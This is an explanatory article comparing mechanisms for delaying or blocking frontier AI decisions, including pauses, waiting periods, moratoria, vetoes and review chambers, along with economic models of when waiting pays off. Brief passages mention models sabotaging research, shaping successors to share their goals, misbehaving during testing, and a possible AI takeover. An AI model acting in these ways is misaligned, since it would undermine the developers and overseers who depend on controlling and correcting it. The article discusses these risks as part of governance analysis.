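# Delay and veto mechanisms for frontier AI development: pauses, moratoria and review chambers compared

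## What are the ways of delaying or blocking a frontier AI decision?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. For each model, the company decides separately whether to train it, whether to use it internally and whether to let the public use it. Delay and veto mechanisms are the rules and powers that can slow or block one of those decisions. A company can apply some of them to itself, while others need a statute and a few would need a treaty.

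In 2026, delaying frontier AI moved from policy proposals into practice. Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed training of their own models, and in June the US government intervened in releases by both. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for a law to slow all frontier AI development. People on every side of the debate use "pause", "moratorium" and "veto" loosely, which causes confusion because a six-week delay that a company imposes on itself has little in common with an international ban on large training runs.

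### Where someone decides to go ahead

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It is also the most expensive, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company's leadership decides when to start, and in the United States it does not need prior approval. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI expressly declines to authorise compulsory preclearance (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). Anyone who wants to delay a model at this point has to argue from a forecast, because there is no model to test yet.

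After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. A large run can change the model's abilities, so the company in effect makes a new decision each time it lets the run continue. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its ideal is a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that AI cannot easily match the rigour of those industries.

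Then the company starts using the model internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts this period at weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Many researchers worry most about companies using a model to help build its successor. If each generation of models builds a more capable one, the result is recursive self-improvement, which doesn't require a public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with crash tests and toy safety, where the main risk is to the consumer. An unreleased model can already write code on the company's network, and thieves can already copy it.

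The company also decides on internal use, though the law has begun to cover it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. A company need not leave the choice to one team. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

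Public release is the decision that outsiders see and that most proposed laws address. The developer normally makes this decision too. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI, a policy group that wants binding federal rules, describes the June interventions as a "de facto" licensing scheme, but notes that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

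Some companies go further and publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot withdraw the model as it could by switching it off on its own servers. Any check on open weights therefore has to come before publication. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues, by contrast, that security comes from broad access rather than from barriers.

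### The mechanisms and what to call them

A *pause* is a temporary stop to a stated activity, with a fixed end date or a stated condition for resuming. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. This pause is partly fixed and partly conditional, because it has a date, which Amodei says the company will move if necessary.

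A *waiting period* is a compulsory interval between two steps that applies to every case, whether or not anyone is worried about it. Lotz also reports that Anthropic is trying a version on itself, waiting 14 days after finishing a model that "advances the frontier" before applying it to research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer one of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. A qualified agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

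A *moratorium* is a ban on a stated activity that lasts until a named body lifts it or a stated condition is met. It can closely resemble a pause, but it typically covers many actors and has no end date. For example, *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an international prohibition based on compute thresholds, which limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. To enforce it, governments would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing models. The "AI moratorium" that the US Congress debated in 2025 would have stopped state laws on AI rather than AI development, as Amodei confirms in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

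The scope of a stop needs to be stated every time, as Amodei's wording shows. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but it also announces Anthropic's delay. The two positions are consistent if he opposes halting the whole field but accepts halting one run.

Unlike all of these, a veto responds to a particular decision by somebody else. A *suspensive veto* is a power to hold up a decision for a limited time, after which the original decision-maker may go ahead. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei wants the US government to be able to halt development of advanced systems temporarily. If such an order lapsed by itself after, say, 90 days, it would be a suspensive veto. An *absolute veto* is a power to block that the original decision-maker cannot override, though on the day it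 is used it looks the same to the affected company as a suspensive one. Amodei proposed an absolute veto in June 2026, to be held by an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator that could block or pull any model posing unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

*Referral* lets some of those involved send a decision to another body before it takes effect. OpenAI's internal process is close to this. Its determinations about a model may go to a Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Much depends on who can refer a decision, because if only the executive who made it can do so, the decisions that would benefit most from referral will probably be the least likely to be referred.

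A *second review body* is separate from the first decider, and its consent or opinion is also needed. A *review chamber* is a second review body built like a house of parliament. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a second review body that the AI companies would fund and a mostly independent board would run. According to TechCentral, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's tests to enter the US market. The body would therefore start by giving opinions and later hold something like an absolute veto.

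Finally, a *supermajority* is a required share of votes larger than one half. The clearest AI example so far comes from lawmaking. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill in Congress needs 60 of 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and 67 senators plus 290 members of the House to override a presidential veto. These requirements make it harder to restrain AI companies, whereas requiring a supermajority of a company's board to approve a model launch would make it harder for the company to proceed.

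### Six features on which they differ

Mechanisms for delaying or blocking a frontier AI decision differ in who can invoke them, what triggers them, what they stop, how long they last, what happens by default, and who can override them. These features matter more than a mechanism's name, because two mechanisms with the same name can differ on most of them.

Companies have already written down many triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that frontier developers' policies commonly include capability thresholds, at which a model's abilities would pose severe risk, and conditions for halting deployment plans. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's commitment to "pause development when necessary" for not specifying what would make a pause necessary or how it would work. Such a commitment leaves the decision entirely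 to the people it is supposed to bind, when they have the most reason to continue.

A delay or block can stop less than it appears to. Anthropic's delay covers a pretraining run, but smaller-scale research continues, which UA.News says will offset part of the lost time. A block on release alone still lets the developer use the model internally, including to work on the next one.

How long a slow review can delay a model depends on the default, which is what happens if nobody decides by the deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its statutory deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under approval regulation, which *Constitutional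 Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes using aviation, drugs and nuclear power as models, a developer needs legal clearance before it may develop or market the product. An understaffed agency could therefore hold up a model indefinitely under approval regulation, unless the law let the developer proceed after a missed deadline, as OpenAI's scheme does.

The table gives the usual form of each mechanism. Particular proposals depart from it.

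| Mechanism | Who can invoke it | Trigger | What it stops | How long | Default | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The company, or a government with the power | An incident, or safeguards that lag behind | One stated activity | To a date or a condition | Resumes at the date; stays stopped if the condition is unmet | Whoever ordered it |
| Waiting period | Nobody: it applies automatically | Completion of a step | The next step | Fixed, sometimes extendable | Goes ahead when time runs out | Whoever set the rule |
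| Moratorium | A legislature, or states by treaty | A shared judgement of risk | A class of activity, for all parties | Open-ended | Stays stopped | The body named to lift it |
| Suspensive veto | A second body or a government | An objection to one decision | That decision | Up to a set limit | Goes ahead | The first decider, once the limit passes |
| Absolute veto | An agency or body with blocking power | A finding of unacceptable risk | That run, use or release | Until the holder relents | Goes ahead if the holder must act to block; stays stopped if it must approve | Not the first decider; perhaps a court or legislature |
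| Referral | A named officer or minority | Doubt or disagreement | The decision in question | Until the other body rules | Depends on the rule | The body that receives it |
| Second review body | Usually nobody: covered decisions go to it | A model above a set threshold | The step under review | The length of the review | Goes ahead if only an opinion is needed; stays stopped if consent is | The first decider, if the body only advises |
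| Supermajority | Any minority large enough to block | A vote | The proposal | Until another vote succeeds | The existing state of affairs | Whoever can change the voting rule |

Ending a stop requires an exit rule that sets out how, by whom and on what evidence the activity may resume, but the duration column does not show this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

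### Two ways to be wrong

Any review can err by letting an unsafe step through (a *wrongful approval*) or by stopping a safe one (a *wrongful block*). Perez illustrates both errors with the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the button. He later died. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure people.

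Making a given safety test stricter reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful blocks. Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers face 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe, and a test gives each a risk score. At one cut-off, the test flags 8 of the unsafe models and 18 of the 90 safe ones, so there are 2 wrongful approvals and 18 wrongful blocks. If the reviewers lower the cut-off and the test then flags 9 unsafe models and 36 safe ones, they prevent one wrongful approval but add 18 wrongful blocks. The change is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does more than 18 times the harm of a wrongful block. A better test could reduce both errors at once.

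These mechanisms all reduce wrongful approvals by accepting some wrongful blocks, but they do so in different ways. Requiring another body's consent adds a chance to catch an unsafe model, but also a chance to stop a safe one by mistake. A suspensive veto, which can only delay a decision, limits the damage from a mistaken objection to the length of the delay. However, if the objector is right and persuades nobody, the unsafe step still goes ahead. Pauses and waiting periods are attractive mainly because they can produce better evidence, but they also briefly block every safe model while that evidence arrives.

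It is hard to know how common each error is. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. That suggests that failing to stop is a frequent problem, but a collection of harms leaves out the stops that prevented nothing. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, writes that policymakers face a similar dilemma, because premature rules may be poorly designed and obstruct progress, while acting slowly may mean tolerating high risk.

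Wrongly blocking a release can do more harm than reducing convenience or profit. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding models back from the public while companies use them internally widens the gap between what those companies have and what society understands, concentrates power, and denies outside safety researchers the best tools. If that is right, blocking a safe release can make a later disaster more likely, so even a reviewer who cares only about safety has reason to fear wrongly blocking a release as well as wrongly allowing one.

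## When is waiting worth what it costs?

Blocking or delaying a safe model does harm. But a company that waits can still release the model later, while a company that has published the weights cannot take them back. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied this kind of asymmetry in decisions such as whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that when a step is irreversible and more information is coming, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Economists call this *option value*. Anyone who only compares today's average benefit with today's average harm leaves it out, and so tends to act too early.

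### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing brings a benefit B of 100 if the model is safe and a loss L of 1,000 if it is unsafe, and the chance p that it is unsafe is 5 percent. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. If the company could only publish now or never, it should publish now.

Now suppose the company can wait while testers examine the model, and that they have a probability r = 0.5 of finding out whether it is safe. If they find out, the company publishes a safe model and shelves an unsafe one, which is worth 95 on average. If they don't, the company publishes anyway, which is worth 45, the same as publishing without waiting. Waiting is therefore worth 70 minus its cost, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 25. That 25 is r × p × L, the chance of catching an unsafe model multiplied by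 the loss avoided. If the testers have no chance of learning anything, waiting is worth 45 minus its cost, so in this example it is never worthwhile.

The formula changes if p is higher. Above about 9 percent, publishing without more information does more expected harm than good, so the company should hold the model back unless the testers clear it. At 20 percent, publishing without testing is worth −120. The tests are then valuable because they can clear a safe model for publication, and they are worth r × (1 − p) × B, or 40. At 1 percent they are worth only 5. Three months of testing can therefore be worth the delay for a doubtful model but not for one that is almost certainly fine.

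The value of waiting also depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and could limit the loss to 100 by switching it off, going ahead is worth 90 and the tests are worth only 2.5. This is a reason to wait longer before publishing weights than before a limited release. But switching a model off doesn't help if the damage is quick or if thieves already have a copy.

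Waiting can also be worthwhile if engineers use the time to make the model safer, even when nobody learns anything about the original risk. Cutting p from 5 to 3 percent raises the value of publishing from 45 to 67, a gain of 22, or 11 for each percentage point. If testers also have a 50 percent chance of discovering the truth, the total gain is 37. This is less than the sum of the separate gains, 22 from the safety work and 25 from testing, because a safer model leaves less risk for the tests to catch.

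### What economic models of AI imply

Nobody knows p or L for a frontier model, and the cost of waiting is also disputed. Economists have tried to estimate these quantities for AI as a whole, with very different results.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) stays closest to the 1974 idea. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. (The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.) As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The best policy in the model is therefore to adopt gradually, starting where a disaster would do least damage and speeding up later.

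With their illustrative numbers, "gradually" means over decades. They assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster will happen, an average of 20 years before it does, a 50 percent chance that a sector using the technology cannot stop using it, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. The better technology spreads more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay takes little away from future output when growth is so fast. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with output, the better technology spreads faster.

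This supports a short pause less than it seems to. On the same numbers, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one only from 20 percent to about 19, and 20 such years lower it to about 8. People would learn almost nothing from a six-week pause unless they spent it investigating.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but concede that early use might help. Gans (2024) considers the case where regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Speeding up adoption then generally makes sense, especially if society can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper, concludes that the case for a pause depends on what people can learn during it. Each assumption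 seems right for some harms. Wide release is probably the only way to find out what chatbots do to schooling, whereas a company can test whether a model helps with weapons before anyone outside has used it.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves out learning and asks how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and that each year of using it carries a 1 or 2 percent chance of ending humanity, figures he describes as "completely made up". In his model, society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the annual risk. For the average American, that value is currently about 6. The limit is 10 at 1 percent risk, so society should continue for a while, but at 2 percent risk it falls to 5, so society should stop immediately.

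How long society should run the AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, as in the logarithmic utility function common in economics, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value somewhat faster, as in another function economists routinely use, society should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. A technical choice about which economists disagree therefore changes the acceptable risk eightfold. The second function still implies caution if AI would make everyone infinitely rich, but not if AI greatly extends life, because people don't tire of extra years of life as they do of extra consumption.

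In this simple version, the yearly danger is the same whether society starts today or after a decade of safety research, so waiting has no benefit. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) adds safety progress during a pause. A correction in August 2025 reported an error in the code for the pause results. With the new code, some pause is optimal for certain parameter values.

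In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases his argument on longer life. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. The average person alive today would then have about 1,400 years left instead of 40. If the only choices are launching now and never launching, launching raises the life expectancy of existing people as long as the chance of extinction is below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, more than the current 40. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation.

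The 97 percent figure has no bearing on a pause, because humanity can wait for safer AI, as a patient can wait for a better surgeon. When Bostrom allows for this, the rule becomes roughly that humanity should keep waiting while each additional year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year, which he puts at 2.5 percent. For a 20 percent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of about eight months, with the risk still near 19 percent at launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the wait is over nine years. If it starts at 20 percent but halves every year, the wait is about two and a half years, and if it shrinks by only a hundredth each year, there is no point in waiting.

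In the more detailed versions of his model, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study it and use it in their work. He therefore favours moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This recommendation depends heavily on that "safety windfall", which nobody has measured. He also adds deliberately weak safety tests. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80 percent of the time, so a single pass is little evidence that it is safe. Under these conditions, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date.

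Bostrom's largest assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is to consider only people alive today. In a forum post of the paper, he says that the companion analysis, aimed at minimising the risk to humanity's survival, "might never get done". Including future generations generally makes waiting more attractive, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a few years' delay would affect them very little. Some risks can still be worth taking, though. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, given the other dangers it faces while it waits. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble more. Haggstrom does not accept that description of his interests. In *full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58, that the AI race endangers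 his chances of reaching 65, and that he finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent".

### Does a pause stop researchers from learning?

In 2023, after an open letter had called for a pause, critics replied that a pause would damage the safety research it was supposed to help. Safety researchers make progress by trying ideas on capable models, seeing what fails and trying again. If training stopped, they would have nothing stronger to work with than GPT-4, the best model at the time. The critics pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and produced mostly theory, much of which the critics thought worthless. They added that safety work and capability work are often the same work, so a ban on one would probably restrict the other. In the worked example, their argument implies that r is close to zero and p barely falls.

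The history is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers before 2020 had no suitable models to experiment on, whereas researchers in a pause would keep every existing model. This matters more in 2026 than in 2023, since those models are now far more capable than GPT-4. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. If so, a pause could produce a lot of research, provided its rules let researchers use strong models and plenty of computing power.

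The objection also depends on which activity stops. A ban on new training runs keeps researchers from studying the next model and whatever new problems it has. During a wait between finishing a model and using it, they can study the finished model, and those may be the most informative weeks they get. Companies already have some weeks like this before a release, whether or not they spend them on safety. Bostrom agrees with the critics that the best evidence comes from the real system, so he puts his pause after the system exists. The feedback argument is therefore a good reason not to stop early and for a long time, but it gives very little reason to oppose a short wait before deployment.

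No one has tried a long, general halt to frontier training, so any estimate of how much safety research would get done during one is still a guess.

### Does progress pile up and then jump?

Another argument from 2023 concerns *overhang*, the progress in chips and methods that accumulates while developers are not allowed to use it. If the price-performance of AI chips kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause on training. Developers could then skip several generations of models, and nobody would have had the chance to find and fix the problems those models would have revealed.

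The 2023 version dealt mainly with hardware, but better methods may matter more. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table combines the two rates and assumes, unrealistically, that a pause slows neither.

| Length of pause | Gain from better chips | Gain from better methods | Combined |
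|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.03 times | 1.13 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.07 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 2.8 times | 3.7 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | about 180 times | about 700 times |

The overhang is small for pauses of the lengths that Anthropic and Amodei have proposed. After a five-year pause it could be enormous, though it would probably be much smaller. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so Carlsmith expects that a pause restricting it would slow their work, though AI systems that do research could speed that work up.

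Most of this progress would have happened without a pause. The danger is that it arrives all at once, and that depends on how the pause ends. Regulators could raise the permitted size of training runs in stages, or tighten the limit as methods improve. Carlsmith prefers restraint that is never lifted in one step. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before moving to the next. The critics of 2023 doubted that governments would lift a pause so carefully, and nothing has tested that since.

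### Lives lost to delay, and Carlsmith's weighing

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, and a six-week delay in training postponed it by six weeks, about seven million more people would die. That is roughly 0.09 percent of the people alive, so for existing people the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points. The estimate of seven million is close to the maximum, because holding back one model for six weeks might not postpone superintelligence by that long, and medical trials would slow down the cures in any case.

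Delay would harm some people more than others. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, and Jones expects poorer people to accept larger gambles for higher living standards. Healthy, well-off regulators may therefore wait longer than many of the people affected would choose. Uncertainty about the rules also does harm. Gans cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability, which suggests that a delay with a known end does less damage than an open-ended threat of delay.

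Carlsmith accepts the logic of Bostrom's comparison but disputes the annual death rate it uses. Around 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 percent, not 2.5. Bostrom's figure comes from assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying each year and 40 years left on average. Carlsmith says he hasn't fully traced the difference between the two estimates, but his seems better for a delay of a few years because it counts the people who would die during it. In the earlier case of a 20 percent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, using 0.75 percent in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but the result still undermines the claim that only short delays are in existing people's interest.

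For humanity as a whole, Carlsmith replaces the death rate with the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. He puts this at about 0.1 percent a year. So another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this would be easy for at least a few years if the risk starts moderately high, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first. He is less confident about decades of delay. The other dangers might also grow during the delay, for example if existing AI models made biological weapons easier to build.

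The same reasoning counts against some supporters of a pause. Carlsmith criticises those who would stop AI over a risk of 1 percent or less, or demand something like a formal proof of safety before restarting. If the risk from AI is 1 percent and other dangers add 0.1 percent a year, a delay of more than ten years would add more risk than it removed, even if it eliminated the AI risk completely. If only existing people count, the limit is about 16 months.

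All of this assumes that people can start and stop a delay rationally and that everyone obeys it. Carlsmith thinks the harder questions arise without that assumption, because enforcing restraint could concentrate power dangerously and rival companies or states might carry on. He still wants governments and companies to build "the brakes" now, so that they can slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger. Setting up the monitoring and legal powers needed for a stop would delay AI much less than stopping would, and people who think a pause is a mistake today could still want to be able to call one later.

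## How do fixed pauses and waiting periods work?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include every major developer, and to be imposed by governments if the labs could not quickly agree. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Other AI research and the use of existing models could continue. Critics of this letter raised the objections about safety research and overhang.

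More than 30,000 people signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter as vague about what needed to stop. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company in July. By September, when the six months would have ended, several developers had made voluntary safety promises to the White House, but they had not written the shared, audited safety protocols the letter had called for.

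The request probably failed mainly because nobody had the power to order the pause and no company wanted to stop alone. But it was also unclear about when the pause should end. It named a minimum period, but also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. If the protocols had been only half written by September, one signatory could have argued for restarting and another for continuing the pause.

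### Ending by date or by condition

A pause with a fixed end date is easy to check and hard to abuse, because a hostile official cannot quietly extend it. The company can also plan around it, but the pause ends even if nobody has learned anything. A pause that ends when the company meets a condition lasts as long as the problem does, and it becomes a moratorium if nobody can meet the condition. Somebody also has to judge whether the company has met it, and the company will press that person to say yes.

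Suppose testers need 20 days to check most new models and 100 days to check the few that behave strangely. A fixed wait of 60 days delays the ordinary models 40 days longer than necessary and allows the strange ones to be released 40 days too early. A pause that ends when testing is complete handles both cases better, provided the testers can tell which kind of model they have.

### Four options for the United States

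*How to pace the US frontier* (2026) covers most of the range between delays set by a date and delays set by a condition. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wrote it shortly after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research. The group calls the proposals tentative and says they are the product of about a week's work.

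The first option is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside a company. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. The companies would keep their revenue. They could still prepare training data before the pause and use it afterwards, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The Project sets no end date for the pause, which it intends as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. In practice, the pause would therefore end when the government, rather than the companies, met a condition.

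Under the second option, companies could resume training, but they would have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. They would also have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with a few exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. The Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research, but publication makes the distinction matter less, because a company that used its safety share for capability research would be funding work that its competitors could use. Strict publication rules might also discourage companies from using their best methods in safety work, so the Project would start the safety share at about 5 percent and raise it if the results were good.

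The third option is a long waiting period. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could build with it, whereas researchers usually get it first. The rule would also delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. If AI speeds up AI research only a little, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, and companies lose little by waiting. If AI speeds it up a lot, they lose a lot, but the danger is also greater. So people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to oppose this rule than to oppose a general pause. The Project recommends adopting either this option or the second, not both.

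The fourth option sets a limit on risk instead of a fixed delay. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over the coming period, and the company would have to keep that risk below the limit, for example 1 percent a month. A company with good safeguards could proceed immediately, while one that had caught its model misbehaving would have to fix the problem first.

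The 1 percent comes from an illustration in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers it to around 40 percent. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would have a combined risk of about 42 percent after 18 months. If the slowdown stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the combined risk would be about 60 percent, so a regulator would have to lower the monthly limit as the period grew longer. The Project points out that 1 percent is enormous by aviation standards, since the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

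The Project prefers the fourth option if a government can carry it out well. A fixed share of computing power gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The Project thinks time is most valuable later, when the risk is higher and stronger models can help with safety research. This agrees with Bostrom's reason for pausing after a dangerous system exists. But risk estimates are matters of judgement. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use a harsh assessment to punish a company it disliked, which would be much harder with a computing share that applied equally to everyone.

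### Amodei's waiting period, step by step

Amodei's proposal of November 2026 resembles the third option but is much shorter. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes him describing recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, and that model the next, with no human involved. A law against only the extreme case would have to define where it begins. A waiting period avoids this by limiting how quickly one model can succeed another.

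The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would start when a company had trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". During that time, the company's researchers could test the new model but would have to use older ones for work on its successors. The wait would then end automatically, without the company having to prove anything, unless a qualified agency extended it.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model has to help build the next one, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, even if AI cut the time for all other work to zero. The wait would therefore limit a runaway process, though the limit is loose by today's standards.

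The law would still have to settle when training ends. Developers save many versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, as they train it, and a wait that began with the first could expire before the last existed. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint's exact weights. The wait for that checkpoint would start then and last 10 days under the first version of the law, though this might later rise to 90. A family of models would fall under the rule as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Otherwise, a company could improve its models in many small steps, none large enough to trigger a wait.

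Under annawang's rule, developers could continue training during the wait, since banning it would encourage them to save fewer checkpoints for testing and would build up an overhang. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, such as a corrected model needed to counter a harmful one, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. The rule would also block all internal use except safety testing, whereas Amodei's blocks only research on future models. Amodei's version restricts the company less, but annawang's is easier to enforce because an auditor only has to check whether somebody is using the model, not decide what the work is for.

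Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period also exempts safety and security work. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can drop the waiting period at any time.

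The exemption lets safety researchers study the new model during the wait, but it is also the easiest way around the rule. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for both.

### How much time the waits would add

Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, will pass before the company loses the ability to stop its AI. On that assumption, a 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, and the AI Futures Project's nine-month wait would add about four and a half years.

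These are upper limits because they assume that nothing useful happens during a wait, but in reality researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. Waits of 60 days delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and waits of 14 days delayed it by 37. If there were six generations, each 60-day wait would delay progress by only 21 days.

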